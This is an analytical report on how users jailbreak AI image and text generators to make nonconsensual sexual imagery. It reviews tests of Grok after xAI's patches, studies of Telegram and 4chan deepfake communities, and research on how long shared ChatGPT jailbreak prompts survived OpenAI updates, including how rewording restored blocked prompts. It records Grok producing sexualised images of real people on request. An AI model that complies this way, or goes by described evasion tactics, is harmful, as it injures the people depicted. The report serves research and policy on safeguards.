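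The Verge's reporters found that Grok now rejected the most obvious requests, but that slightly different ones still produced highly sexualised images, even on free accounts, according to a summary in The Hans India. In a later test, described in Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, the reporters could still use Grok to undress men in images in the app, on the website and on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for the garments X had named but produced pictures of people in comparable ones. The patch seems to have covered the requests that had made the news. Critics had said much the same of Microsoft's patch for celebrity deepfakes two years earlier.

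The app and website had been the worse problem from the start. In early January, WIRED reviewed about 1,200 shared links to material from Grok Imagine. AI Forensics, which worked on that story, reported that the material included full nudity and sexual acts and was far more explicit than anything it saw from the public account. On 19 January, five days after the announcement, its researchers analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders can see conversations only when users share them, so this was not a random sample of what people make. Much of the material may have shown invented adults, though the researchers identified deepfakes of politicians and images of people they suspected were minors.

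*Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Euronews, Desmarais's own outlet, asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January and got none. Grok replied that new content blocks were in place. The test shows that Grok refused some requests, but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence of how they work.

### Nine reporters and their own photographs

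Reuters ran the most careful published test, which appears in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Six male and three female reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up stories in which the person in the photograph had not consented. Using their own photographs let them test Grok on real faces without harming a stranger.

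In the first batch, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45 cases the Reuters reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. In a second batch, on 27 and 28 January, 29 of 43 attempts succeeded, or 67 percent. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what had changed between the two batches.

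People using jailbreaks normally hide the purpose of their requests, but the Reuters reporters stated it outright. Grok still complied in most cases, even though this should have made refusal easier. It described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Other failed attempts ended in an error message, no reply or a picture of someone else.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no images when given the same or nearly the same requests, so companies could block plain requests of this kind with the technology of January 2026. The reporters did not try to trick these products, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how well the products would have resisted a determined group.

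Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, and Grok did not produce any. xAI's rules banned showing real people "in a pornographic manner", a ban that arguably did not cover pictures of a colleague in swimwear. Some of the 74 successful attempts may therefore have stayed within xAI's written rules, even though the pictures were cruel.

### From spring to autumn

When NBC News looked again in April, it found dozens of nonconsensual sexualised images that users had shared publicly on X in the previous month, according to NewsX. It also found that some users had discovered wordings and sequences of steps that got past the safeguards. X's safety team responded that it prohibits "using our tools to undress real people". NBC was looking for examples and did not estimate a total, so a rate of decline cannot be calculated by comparing its dozens with January's millions.

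By June xAI had tightened restrictions on the separate app and website too. It told the Canadian regulator that only subscribers could generate images in the Grok Imagine section, and that free users of the chat section could make only a limited number. It had also improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing, and was testing a system that uses more of a request's context. The regulator had recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could demonstrate adequate safeguards. They refused to suspend it but agreed to yearly audits by an outside firm.

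WIRED returned to the subject that month with an analysis of hundreds of public links, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Reporters found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a politician. Some had appeared on X only days before. But Grok's website doesn't show when a user made an image, so some of the material could predate the latest restrictions.

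WIRED also tried its own requests on rival products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one and produced an image for another. Henry Ajder, a researcher who has tracked deepfakes for nearly a decade, said that Grok and X had made some changes but were still below the standard of other mainstream tools.

In July the security firm Mindgard found a simple jailbreak that made Grok produce sexual and violent images without an explicit request for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

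### Three kinds of failure

An image can appear after a fix for three reasons: someone found a new jailbreak, the company fixed one route and left another open, or the company's rules allowed the image. Only the first shows users beating a patch, although people often cite these tests together as proof that users keep doing so.

| Date | Change | What outsiders found afterwards | Likely kind of failure |
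|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Grok Imagine launches with a "spicy" mode | Topless celebrity videos on a reporter's first try | Product allowed it |
| 23–24 December 2025 | Editing button on X | Bouchaud: 53 percent of 20,000 images showed minimal attire | Mostly product allowed it |
| 8–9 January 2026 | Paywall on the public account; xAI also reports a block on sexualised images there | Free editing elsewhere on X the same day; share of images with minimal attire under 10 percent by 13–14 January | One route only |
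| 14 January 2026 | Limits on images of real people in revealing clothing | Reuters: 45 of 55 attempts, then 29 of 43; The Verge: reworded requests and edits of men still worked | One route only, gaps in the rules, some jailbreaks |
| April 2026 | X restates its ban on undressing real people | NBC News had found dozens of images on X in a month | Some jailbreaks |
| By June 2026 | Paid access and better detection in the app and on the website | WIRED: dozens of deepfakes among hundreds of undated links | Jailbreaks and permissive rules |
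| July 2026 | No specific fix | Mindgard: a simple jailbreak | Jailbreak |

The January tests drew the most attention, but they are the weakest evidence that jailbreak groups outpace patches, because the companies could have restricted all three routes on the same day. Patching only the public account faster would have made no difference.

The Verge's reworded requests are harder to classify. They got past a safeguard, so they count as jailbreaks wherever xAI's rules forbade the result. But the reporters did not establish whether the same wordings had worked before 14 January. If the wordings had worked, the patch was too narrow, and users did not need to discover anything new to get around it.

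The spring and summer reports offer better evidence that new jailbreaks existed, but not of when anyone first found them. No reporter has matched the tips that Telegram users exchanged to particular patches. Mindgard's jailbreak came from professional researchers, and Axios describes images of nude women and bloody body parts but does not say that they showed real people. There is good evidence that some users could get past Grok's safeguards months after xAI strengthened them, but almost none of how long each jailbreak lasted.

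xAI's permissive rules made its patches harder to get right. Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". A company that bans all nudity can train an output check to recognise naked bodies and block them. xAI's check must also work out whether a realistic face belongs to an actual person, which the picture alone may not reveal. Users who want NCII can then practise on a generator that already makes nude images, and they need to defeat only the part of the safeguard that protects real people.

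The same distinction appears in lawsuits. In July, xAI sued a user over such images (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Virginia and Oregon instead blamed the product's design in suits they filed in November, according to *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026).

### How much the fixes helped

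The fixes reduced the abuse on X. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January appeared to have cut the generation of "undressing" images of real people, and that such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Social Media Today also reports that the January restrictions slowed the flow of these images there. Together with AI Forensics' measurements, this is fairly strong evidence, since it comes from people who had good reason to criticise xAI.

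Some users also complained on Reddit and deepfake forums that Grok's moderation had become stricter. They had no motive to make the company look good, and their complaints suggest that at least some of their methods had stopped working. But anyone who still had a reliable jailbreak had good reason to keep quiet about it, so the complaints cannot show what share of users the filters stopped.

In March, X Corp. told the Canadian regulator that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. That is surprisingly modest compared with what AI Forensics had found, which was a fall of more than four fifths in the share of images showing people in minimal attire, on top of the fall in the number of images. The two figures may measure different things, because a count of violations depends on how many the company detects, and X Corp. was also searching harder for them.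 The regulator objected that the company had not said what total it had halved.

When the regulator asked xAI how many harmful or nonconsensual deepfakes of adults and minors Grok had generated, xAI answered that it had no reliable way to count them for the separate app and website. It has since promised quarterly reports with statistics on whether its safeguards work.

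## Studies of many groups: who finds, teaches and sells

A reporter inside one Telegram group can describe how its members cooperate, but not how common such cooperation is. Since mid-2025, several research teams have collected posts in bulk from Telegram, 4chan and Reddit and counted what people ask for, offer and sell. Most of the communities they studied make or trade NCII by any means available, and only some of the members jailbreak hosted generators. Researchers can therefore also use the counts to estimate how much of the abuse depends on jailbreaks.

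### What members of Telegram groups ask for

AI Forensics' *Harassment As Infrastructure*, from April 2026, covers 2,788,751 messages posted from 22 December 2025 to 10 February 2026 in eight Italian and eight Spanish groups and channels, most of them private. The researchers searched for slang that such communities use, then followed invitation links from one group to the next. They counted keywords, sorted links by hand and read a subset of the conversations, but saved no pictures. They found 24,671 accounts that had posted at least once.

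Only 19,102 of the messages came from the Spanish groups, and many of the Italian messages are near-identical posts that members sent repeatedly. The totals therefore mostly describe a few very busy Italian groups.

AI Forensics reproduces examples of members swapping prompts for Grok and Gemini but did not count them, so it is unknown how often such prompts appeared beside advertisements for nudifying bots. Prompts for Grok may also have been unusually common during part of the study period, which included the weeks when Grok was most permissive.

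The figures for bots are also imprecise. The word "bot" appears 16,232 times, or about six times per thousand messages, but some of those bots find a woman's address or break into her phone. Words for undressing appear in 777 messages and "deepfake" in 170. A keyword search misses slang and misspellings, so the true numbers are probably higher. Even so, most of the discussion seems to have been about photographs and videos of girlfriends, former partners and acquaintances, with AI as one tool among several.

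Links give a clearer picture of what members advertised. Members shared 898 links that appeared to lead outside Telegram, but about 350 of these were disguised links back into it, probably to avoid moderation. Roughly half of the disguised links opened "AI girlfriend" bots, and 19 percent (about 67) opened nudifying bots. About 19 others of the 898 led to outside websites and apps that can make sexual images. These numbers can't be compared with the use of jailbreaks, because a member can paste a prompt into the chat without a link.

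The Guardian looked at more channels in less detail. Infobae's *Al menos 150 canales de Telegram difunden desnudos deepfake generados por IA* (2026) reports that the newspaper identified at least 150 channels spreading AI-made nudes, in countries including Britain, Brazil, China, Nigeria, Russia and India. Some charged to undress a woman in a photograph or make a sexual video of her. Others gave away pictures of celebrities, influencers and women with no public profile. LiFO's *Telegram* adds that men used one Chinese-language channel, which had almost 25,000 subscribers, to share AI-made videos of their first loves and their girlfriends' best friends.

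Followers of these channels also traded advice about tools. Anne Craanen, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London, told the Guardian that Telegram helps people circulate tips for getting around the barriers AI developers put up. ISD's *Telegram channels a key part of nonconsensual imagery ecosystem* (2026) summarises her view that the channels are central to a wider system for making and spreading NCII. But the Guardian's figure of 150 covers channels that show or sell fake nudes, which a channel can do without discussing jailbreaks, so it is not a count of groups that share exploits.

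Other counts cover nudifying services. Indicator's *Misleading video turns Italy PM into unlikely anti-American icon* cites Wired's finding that more than 1.4 million accounts had signed up to 39 deepfake bots and channels on Telegram, though one person may have joined several. In September 2026, the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar identified 36 Telegram chatbots that make nude pictures or videos of real people, according to Martinsen's *Advarer mod nøgenbilleder på Telegram* (2026).

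### Requests on 4chan

Posts on 4chan are public, so researchers can follow a request from the first post to the reply. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts made between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on one 4chan board where people posted photographs and asked others to sexualise them. Using automated detectors, the researchers identified 15,902 AI-made sexual images and 8,203 videos.

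Of these items, 55.78 percent showed people who were not celebrities, with a higher share among videos (60.26 percent) than images (53.47 percent). Of the 16,876 requests, 12,615, or about 75 percent, were for someone who was not famous. The researchers counted any influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, so the remaining targets were mostly private people.

Cui and colleagues present this as a large shift, since non-celebrities made up only 4.7 percent of targets in earlier work. Part of the difference must come from where researchers looked, because one marketplace that earlier teams studied allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule. The tool that sorted the targets matched human labels on only 88 of 100 test images. It labeled someone a celebrity only when it was very confident, so it probably misfiled some minor celebrities as ordinary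 people. The finding that private people are common targets is solid, but how much their share has grown is less clear.

A technical change may explain some of the growth. Adapting an image model to draw a particular person used to take about 20 clear photographs, which are easier to find for an actress than for a classmate. Newer image and video models can work from one photograph.

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a different 4chan board over a longer period. They collected 282,154 comments from 9 June to 21 November 2025, along with 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI images. Two researchers labelled a few hundred 4chan posts by hand, and the team then trained software to label the rest. On 200 fresh posts, the software scored 0.85 out of 1 for recognising a poster's role and 0.68 for recognising what the poster was doing.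 Most of its errors were missed labels, so the counts tend to be too low.

The success rate for requests differs sharply between the two studies. Cui and colleagues found a matching picture in the same thread for 22.6 percent of requests, while Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for a picture, or 0.4 percent, got one in reply. One of the boards existed for requests, and the other was mainly for showing off pictures and sharing tools. Cui and colleagues also compared faces across the whole thread, so they caught pictures that nobody had posted as a direct reply. Medeiros and colleagues worked from text and reply links and would have missed those. By either method, most requests did not get a picture.

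### Makers and teachers

A small number of users posted a large share of the items on the request board. Cui and colleagues found 61 users who posted under a name and had each shared at least five items. Together they had posted 4,981 items, or 20.66 percent of the total. The most productive had posted 780, and the top ten had posted about 65 percent of the group's items, or roughly 13.5 percent of everything on the board.

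About 91 percent of the board's posts were anonymous, so nobody knows how many people made them. The 20.66 percent is best read as a minimum for the share made by the 61 busiest people on the board, because some anonymous makers may have been more productive than the named ones.

These makers also influenced what others asked for. Makers had started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the busiest maker opened a new thread. Several makers set conditions: one accepted only requests for women the requester knew in real life, and another was more likely to choose a woman if the requester gave her name and explained how he knew her. A man with no technical skill could therefore get a picture of a woman by supplying a photograph and some personal details about her.

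People who make synthetic NCII are rewarded partly with status. ISD's *High risk small platforms*, a study of how 4chan users talk about such images, found that about 38 percent of posts contained the language of a request and that many posts glorified the makers.

Medeiros and colleagues sorted the people on the board they studied into roles based on their posts. "Genners" share generated pictures, requesters ask for pictures or tools, and socialisers chat and react. Promoters advertise nudifying services, mostly on Reddit. "Educators" share tools and guides and answer technical questions. The same person can have several roles because the researchers labelled posts rather than people. Only 3,659 posts, or 1.3 percent, came from someone acting as an educator, but posts that shared tools got more replies on average than any other kind.

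The study's best-known figure is that educators are linked to 56.3 percent of the transitions from newcomer to creator. It covers only users who posted under a name, because the researchers could not follow the others over time. Of these 391 users, 172 were creators at some point, meaning that they shared generated pictures. In the first post the researchers saw, 101 of them were already creators. The other 71 started in a different role, usually as socialisers, and 40 of them (56.3 percent) had interacted with an educator before they first shared a picture.

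With a sample of only 71, the 95 percent margin of error on the 56 percent share (40 of 71) is 1.96 × √(0.563 × 0.437 / 71), or about 11.5 percentage points. The true share for users like these could therefore be between 45 and 68 percent. Named users may also behave differently from the anonymous majority.

The bigger problem is that the 56.3 percent does not show that educators led users to make pictures. Someone who has already decided to make pictures will look for a teacher, and someone who posts a lot will run into educators anyway. Judging the educators' influence would require the same percentage for the 219 named users who never shared a generated picture. If half of them had also talked to an educator, the 56.3 percent would be weak evidence of influence.

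The researchers suggest that the figure may be a lower bound because they could not count people who had learned before the study began. Leaving those people out makes 71 too low as a count of new creators, but it doesn't show whether they were more or less likely to have had help. A better reason to suspect an underestimate is that people can learn from a guide without speaking to its author, and users posted the same guide links at the top of each new thread.

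Most of the guides cover open-weight models. They include instructions for training LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model to draw a particular person. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 156 finished LoRAs, which targeted 141 famous women and no men. When one user asked how to make pictures of people he knew, another pointed him to the guide and boasted of having made LoRAs for every girl he knew. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, 17 of the 61 named makers gave technical advice as well as pictures.

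Skilled members thus help others by fulfilling requests and by teaching, and a patch to a hosted generator affects the two differently. A maker who fulfils requests with a jailbroken chatbot has to stop when the patch arrives, as do the people who depend on him, while someone who has learned to run an open-weight model at home can carry on.

### Where the money comes from

Barter is far more common than selling in the Telegram groups that AI Forensics studied. Members wrote "I exchange" in 243,758 messages and "I sell" in 1,483, a ratio of about 164 to 1. Repeated posts inflate both numbers but are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

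The people who do charge mostly sell access. Buyers typically paid 20 to 50 euros for lifetime entry to a channel or archive, or subscribed from 5 euros a month. They paid through PayPal, cryptocurrency or Bizum, a Spanish bank transfer service. Some administrators also made newcomers first join channels about gambling or cryptocurrency trading, so the audience itself had value. Many of the archives held real photographs, and some of the advertised material showed children or rape.

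Commissions are a second source of income. Cui and colleagues describe makers who used the free pictures they posted on 4chan as a portfolio. These makers put a Telegram or Discord contact in their user name or in the thread, and took private orders on those apps, usually for a fee. The researchers could not follow the private orders, so it is unclear how many the makers received or what they earned.

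Nudifying services reward ordinary users for advertising them. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one of 54 commercial nudifying apps, and two thirds of them included a referral link. One promotion offered users two free credits, the app's own currency, whenever a friend bought some. The average promoter posted links 2.4 times, so the advertising came from many occasional users who wanted free pictures, perhaps with some automated accounts among them. One Telegram advertisement that AI Forensics saw offered recruits 40 percent of a bot's takings and promised 30 to 60 dollars a day, though the recruiter had every reason to exaggerate.

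Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, describe similar promotion and sales on adult forums, 4chan and X. Customers can also find these tools in less obscure places. Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, reports that developers hid explicit generators inside apps that claimed to offer pet portraits, language lessons or fitness features.

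Some of the bots may be resellers. For *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, Jarvis reviewed the menus, prices and payment screens of Telegram bots over two weeks in June 2026 for the Centre for Information Resilience, an investigations group. Bots that appeared to be separate had the same menus, price tiers, error messages and watermarks. One explanation is that their operators take the customer's money, send the photograph to a larger supplier and keep the difference. Jarvis calls this plausible but did not prove it for every bot. He also examined public code that someone could use to build such a bot from freely available parts with little difficulty, so an operator doesn't necessarily need a supplier or a jailbreak.

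Jailbreaks are rarely offered for sale. In the Telegram groups, AI Forensics saw members share and ask for prompts, while the advertised prices were for archives, channels and bots. A prompt is hard to sell more than once because the first buyer can pass it on. Someone with a good jailbreak can probably earn more by keeping it secret and selling the pictures.

People also sell jailbreaks outside image generation. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes work by Open Measures, a company that tracks fringe platforms, on where jailbreakers gather and trade. That work is about cybercrime, where the profit comes from selling stolen data. It is evidence that people can make money from jailbreaking in general, but we can infer little from it about image generators.

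### How much of this depends on jailbreaks

Most of the AI-generated pictures on 4chan seem to come from open-weight models, which nobody needs to jailbreak. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. It attributed 42.4 percent of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 percent to Flux, and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, another open-weight model. The researchers also saw jailbreaks of general-purpose services in the threads, but only "in a small number of instances".

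Hosted generators may have been used more than that, because the detector's guesses put about 42 percent of the images under other models. The researchers also left out 2,363 altered photographs, about a tenth of all items, because the detector often mistook them for real. In these, someone had edited out a woman's clothes and left the rest of the picture alone, which is close to what many people were asking Grok to do that winter.

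Medeiros and colleagues also found signs of hosted generators in users' discussions. Grok accounted for 1,295 of about 10,000 mentions of models, slightly ahead of Stable Diffusion with 1,167. The researchers infer from this that jailbroken general-purpose models make up a significant part of the activity. The counts don't show that much, because a user who mentions Grok may be praising it, complaining that it refused or talking about the news. Grok's "spicy" mode, which arrived during the study, also allowed some sexual material without a jailbreak. Stable Diffusion, the other model they cite, is open-weight.

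Users' requests for resources support the same conclusion as the detector's results. Three quarters were for tools to make pictures independently, such as models, add-ons and the software to run them. That category also included prompts, but LoRAs, models and file-sharing services alone made up 67 percent of the requests. Users reacted well to people who shared add-ons, while 30 percent of the reactions to links for commercial nudifying services were negative.

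More recent posts suggest continued interest in open-weight tools. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, written with the American Sunlight Project, found more than 36,000 posts about AI image-making on another 4chan board between 20 May and 8 September 2026. Many of the posts were harmless, and Open Measures did not count how many concerned jailbreaks. Users shared dozens of guides, most of which linked to commercial and open-weight tools and explained how to run them offline on personal devices. The guides rarely mentioned NCII, though people who wanted to make it often replied. Discussion rose after 4chan closed its busiest board for such requests in May, but an American law against sharing NCII took full effect the same month, so it is hard to say what drove the increase.

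4chan is not typical, however, because its users include many of the most technically skilled people in this trade. According to Cui and colleagues, running a common image model takes a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and running a video model takes one with 24, which is more than many users have. The Telegram members who trade prompts for Grok and Gemini may have no other way to make a picture themselves. A patch matters more to them, though they can still turn to a nudifying bot.

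The 4chan board produced about 590 items a day. In early January 2026, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day on X, by The New York Times' conservative estimate, or more than 300 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the pictures on 4chan were far more explicit and many of Grok's showed women in swimwear. But a single hosted generator can produce more abuse than a whole community of skilled users, and most people got what they wanted from Grok simply by asking.

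Much of the explicit material that researchers can trace comes from open-weight models. Nudifying services sell the same result to people without technical skills, and the largest known surge came from a product with weak safeguards. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that exploit groups and their jailbreaks are behind most synthetic NCII. Jailbreaks matter most to people who want more than a hosted generator allows but cannot run their own model. None of the studies measured how many such people there are.

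### Groups that researchers cannot see

All these counts depend on what researchers could access. AI Forensics entered private groups, but much of the exchange in the large Italian ones had moved to private conversations. The word "private" appears 21,045 times in the messages, often in an invitation to continue elsewhere. Most of the Spanish groups banned private exchanges, so everyone had to contribute in front of the others. Many groups also delete messages automatically after 24 hours.

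Some groups admit only people who take part in the abuse. One Italian administrator demanded a photograph of a woman from anyone who wanted to join. A researcher could not ethically meet that condition, so the strictest groups are probably missing from every sample.

Experienced users are more likely to know how to get into private groups. Medeiros and colleagues labelled 8 percent of the 4chan posts as the work of "veterans", people with a user name or a long memory of the community. Those posts contained 20 percent of the mentions of Telegram and 34 percent of the mentions of a more secretive messaging app. Some veterans wrote that they kept their more extreme pictures for private groups, partly because they believed the law did not reach them there.

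The same people have reason to keep a good jailbreak private, so public posts may understate how many jailbreaks exist and how well they work. But a method shared within a closed group of 50 people can reach outsiders only if a member takes commissions, offers it through a bot or leaks it.

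## How long shared jailbreaks last: evidence from collected prompts

To measure how long a group's jailbreaks keep working, researchers need a dated collection of prompts, so that they can tell when someone first shared a prompt, where it spread and when it stopped working. Counts of members and messages are not enough. Researchers have published such collections for text chatbots, but apparently none for image generators.

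*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest collection of jailbreak prompts, covering December 2022 to December 2023, roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. The chatbots in it are long out of date, but it is still the best record of how shared jailbreaks spread and how one real patch affected them.

### Image prompts without a history

Researchers use existing collections of image-generator prompts to test safeguards. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) draws on 6,105 prompts from four rounds of a public contest, whose participants looked for innocent-seeming requests that produced unsafe pictures. The contest recorded which prompts worked at the time but not how long they kept working, and the participants were not members of exploit groups.

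*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses several other sets. One contains 500 toxic 4chan posts that earlier researchers chose because they read like picture captions, so it is not a set of shared jailbreaks. *Unmasking the Canvas* (2025), a benchmark for jailbreaks of image generators, uses harmful themes from the text prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected.

The studies of 4chan come closer, because every post has a date. Medeiros and colleagues counted 6,209 posts that mentioned prompts, or 2.2 percent of the posts in their five and a half months of data. But readers can't tell from a mention whether the prompt worked that day, and much of the discussion concerned open-weight models, which need no jailbreak. The text collections are the only substitute for data on how long a jailbreak lasts.

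### Families of prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

Many of the jailbreaks were variants of one another. To group them, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into the other for every pair. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then used an algorithm that finds densely linked clusters to sort the prompts into 131 families. The paper calls these families "communities", though the term refers to similar texts and not to groups of people.

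Most families were small and short-lived. About 91 percent had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these families in two places over 42 days. For the 11 larger families the researchers examined, the average was 24 accounts in seven places over 208 days. At least three of the 11 were still gaining prompts when the collection ended in December 2023, so the true average duration is probably longer.

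Luck and early attention may have mattered as much as quality in determining which jailbreaks spread. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, prompts from the small families succeeded in 64.4 percent of attempts, compared with 68.5 percent for the large families. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread the jailbreaks that work and let the others disappear, which may be part of the explanation.

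Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Only 28 accounts, or 3.5 percent, kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared an average of nine each, which would make about 250 prompts, or 18 percent of the collection, if none overlapped. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Pictures on 4chan also came disproportionately from a few persistent makers. A patch that led a few dozen persistent users to give up could therefore have mattered more than one that annoyed hundreds of people who shared only once.

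### From private servers to public websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later, so a company that watched only websites would usually have found them late. From September 2023, however, websites contributed about three quarters of the jailbreaks. Two of the large families appeared on only one website.

Some Discord users deliberately slowed the spread of prompts by asking others not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found these servers through a public directory, so they probably missed the most secretive groups.

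It is unclear how much the secrecy helped. Nobody has directly compared the lifetimes of secret and public jailbreaks, and a company still sees every prompt that users send to its own chatbot.

Five prompts in the collection succeeded in over 95 percent of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. That is the collection's best-known figure for how long a jailbreak lasts, but it measures how long people could find the prompt. The prompt may have stopped working earlier, since a text can stay on a website long after a patch has made it useless.

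### What OpenAI's November update stopped

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 large families on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. They asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts. The questions ranged from malware and fraud to legal advice and political lobbying, so some successes were much less harmful than others.

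They then compared three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had released during 2023. They also tried 129 prompts from the smaller families.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
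| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference. A jailbreak shared in March could therefore have kept working for eight months, until November. However, the researchers tested the versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, and the ChatGPT website may have had other checks that shortened that period.

The November update was far more effective. After it, 39 of the 55 prompts from the large families (71 percent) succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, including those that had worked best on the earlier versions. People had been refining prompts in some of these families since January.

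After the update, asking a question plainly was more likely to get an answer than using a typical jailbreak. The new version even refused simple arithmetic when it was placed inside one of the old jailbreak prompts. It seems to have been recognising the jailbreaks rather than the harmful questions. OpenAI had not announced any such safeguard, so Shen and colleagues inferred it from these refusals.

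This kind of patch is attractive to a company because it rarely inconveniences legitimate users. Hardly anyone sends a known jailbreak for an innocent reason. But the patch protects only against prompts similar to those the company already knows.

Jailbreaks from the smaller families survived somewhat better. Three of the 129 still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, two of them from Discord and one from a website. This fits the idea that an obscure jailbreak outlasts a popular one because the company is less likely to have seen it, although three prompts are weak evidence.

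The update did not end the sharing either. Of the 11 large families for which Shen and colleagues list dates, five gained new prompts after 6 November. The other six had already stopped growing, one of them in May, so a family can also die out when its users lose interest or find something better. Some of the later prompts may have been meant for other chatbots, and the dates do not show whether the new variants worked.

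### Small changes to old prompts

Shen and colleagues next used software to reword the disabled jailbreaks and tried them again on the November version. Changing 1 percent of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 0.477 to 0.517. Changing 5 percent raised it to 0.778, and 10 percent to 0.857.

These widely quoted figures describe the best case. The average across all the prompts was 0.103 before rewording and 0.269, 0.388 and 0.279 after the same three amounts of change. It was highest at 5 percent, probably because heavier rewording spoiled many prompts even as it helped the strongest. Even at 5 percent, rewording restored only about half of the success lost to the update.

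The rewording took little effort. On average, the software needed seven to ten tries to make a prompt succeed more often than it had just after the patch, and fewer than four for the most effective prompts. This was a low bar for most prompts, since many hardly worked after the patch. Still, one person could make ten tries in an evening, and a group could share the work.

The patch stopped jailbreaks from many different families, but a slightly altered copy of a blocked prompt could get through. A user who copied an old prompt from a website usually got a refusal, but he had a fair chance of success if he kept altering it. Most members of exploit groups copy prompts, so they would have had to wait for one of the few who experiment to find a version that worked.

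The experiment also gave OpenAI no chance to respond to the reworded prompts, which it could have added to whatever list or training set the safeguard relied on. The researchers did not factor in the risk that a user would lose his account after repeated failures.

On these figures, the people sharing jailbreaks were well ahead of OpenAI in 2023, mostly because OpenAI was slow to respond. The company may have taken as long as eight months to block prompts that anyone could read on public websites, and a few rewordings could make the strongest ones work again. If OpenAI had blocked the same prompts within a week, their users would have had to reword them every week, and would have succeeded only some of the time.

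### Second looks at the 2023 data

Piet and colleagues re-examined the released data because they wanted to train detectors on it. Of the 2,674 entries left after removing duplicates, only 938 were jailbreaks that a user could combine with any harmful request. More than a thousand others were long role-playing stories, each written to get one kind of explicit text. The data therefore contained fewer reusable jailbreaks than the original labels indicate. This matters less for the test of the November update, because Shen and colleagues ran those prompts and recorded the answers.

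The discarded stories may be the more relevant kind for image generators. A man who wants only nude pictures does not need a jailbreak that also works for malware. A single-purpose jailbreak may attract fewer users and less attention, but it does everything a group devoted to NCII needs.

The same researchers used 188 archived copies of the website where users voted on jailbreaks to follow 76 prompts through 2023. One favourite after another rose and faded. The votes measure popularity, so a prompt could have faded because it stopped working or because a newer one was more exciting. The replacements were not very original, and a detector trained on the first month's jailbreaks could still recognise most of the later ones.

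Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) challenge the idea of an arms race more broadly in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They analysed 2.2 million chatbot conversations, including some from events and websites where people deliberately test chatbots' limits. By a dozen measures, such as vocabulary and predictability, the jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. In the one large dataset with usable dates, the attempts also did not become more complex over time. The chatbot's replies in that dataset became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers conclude that ordinary users' attempts have reached a limit in complexity and that safeguards can overtake them.

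But Shen and colleagues found that the June version of GPT-3.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor. Both findings can be true, because Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever software rated both the user's messages and the replies as toxic. This measure includes users who were merely abusive and misses jailbreaks written in polite language. An update could make replies to abusive users less toxic without stopping someone who had copied an effective jailbreak prompt.

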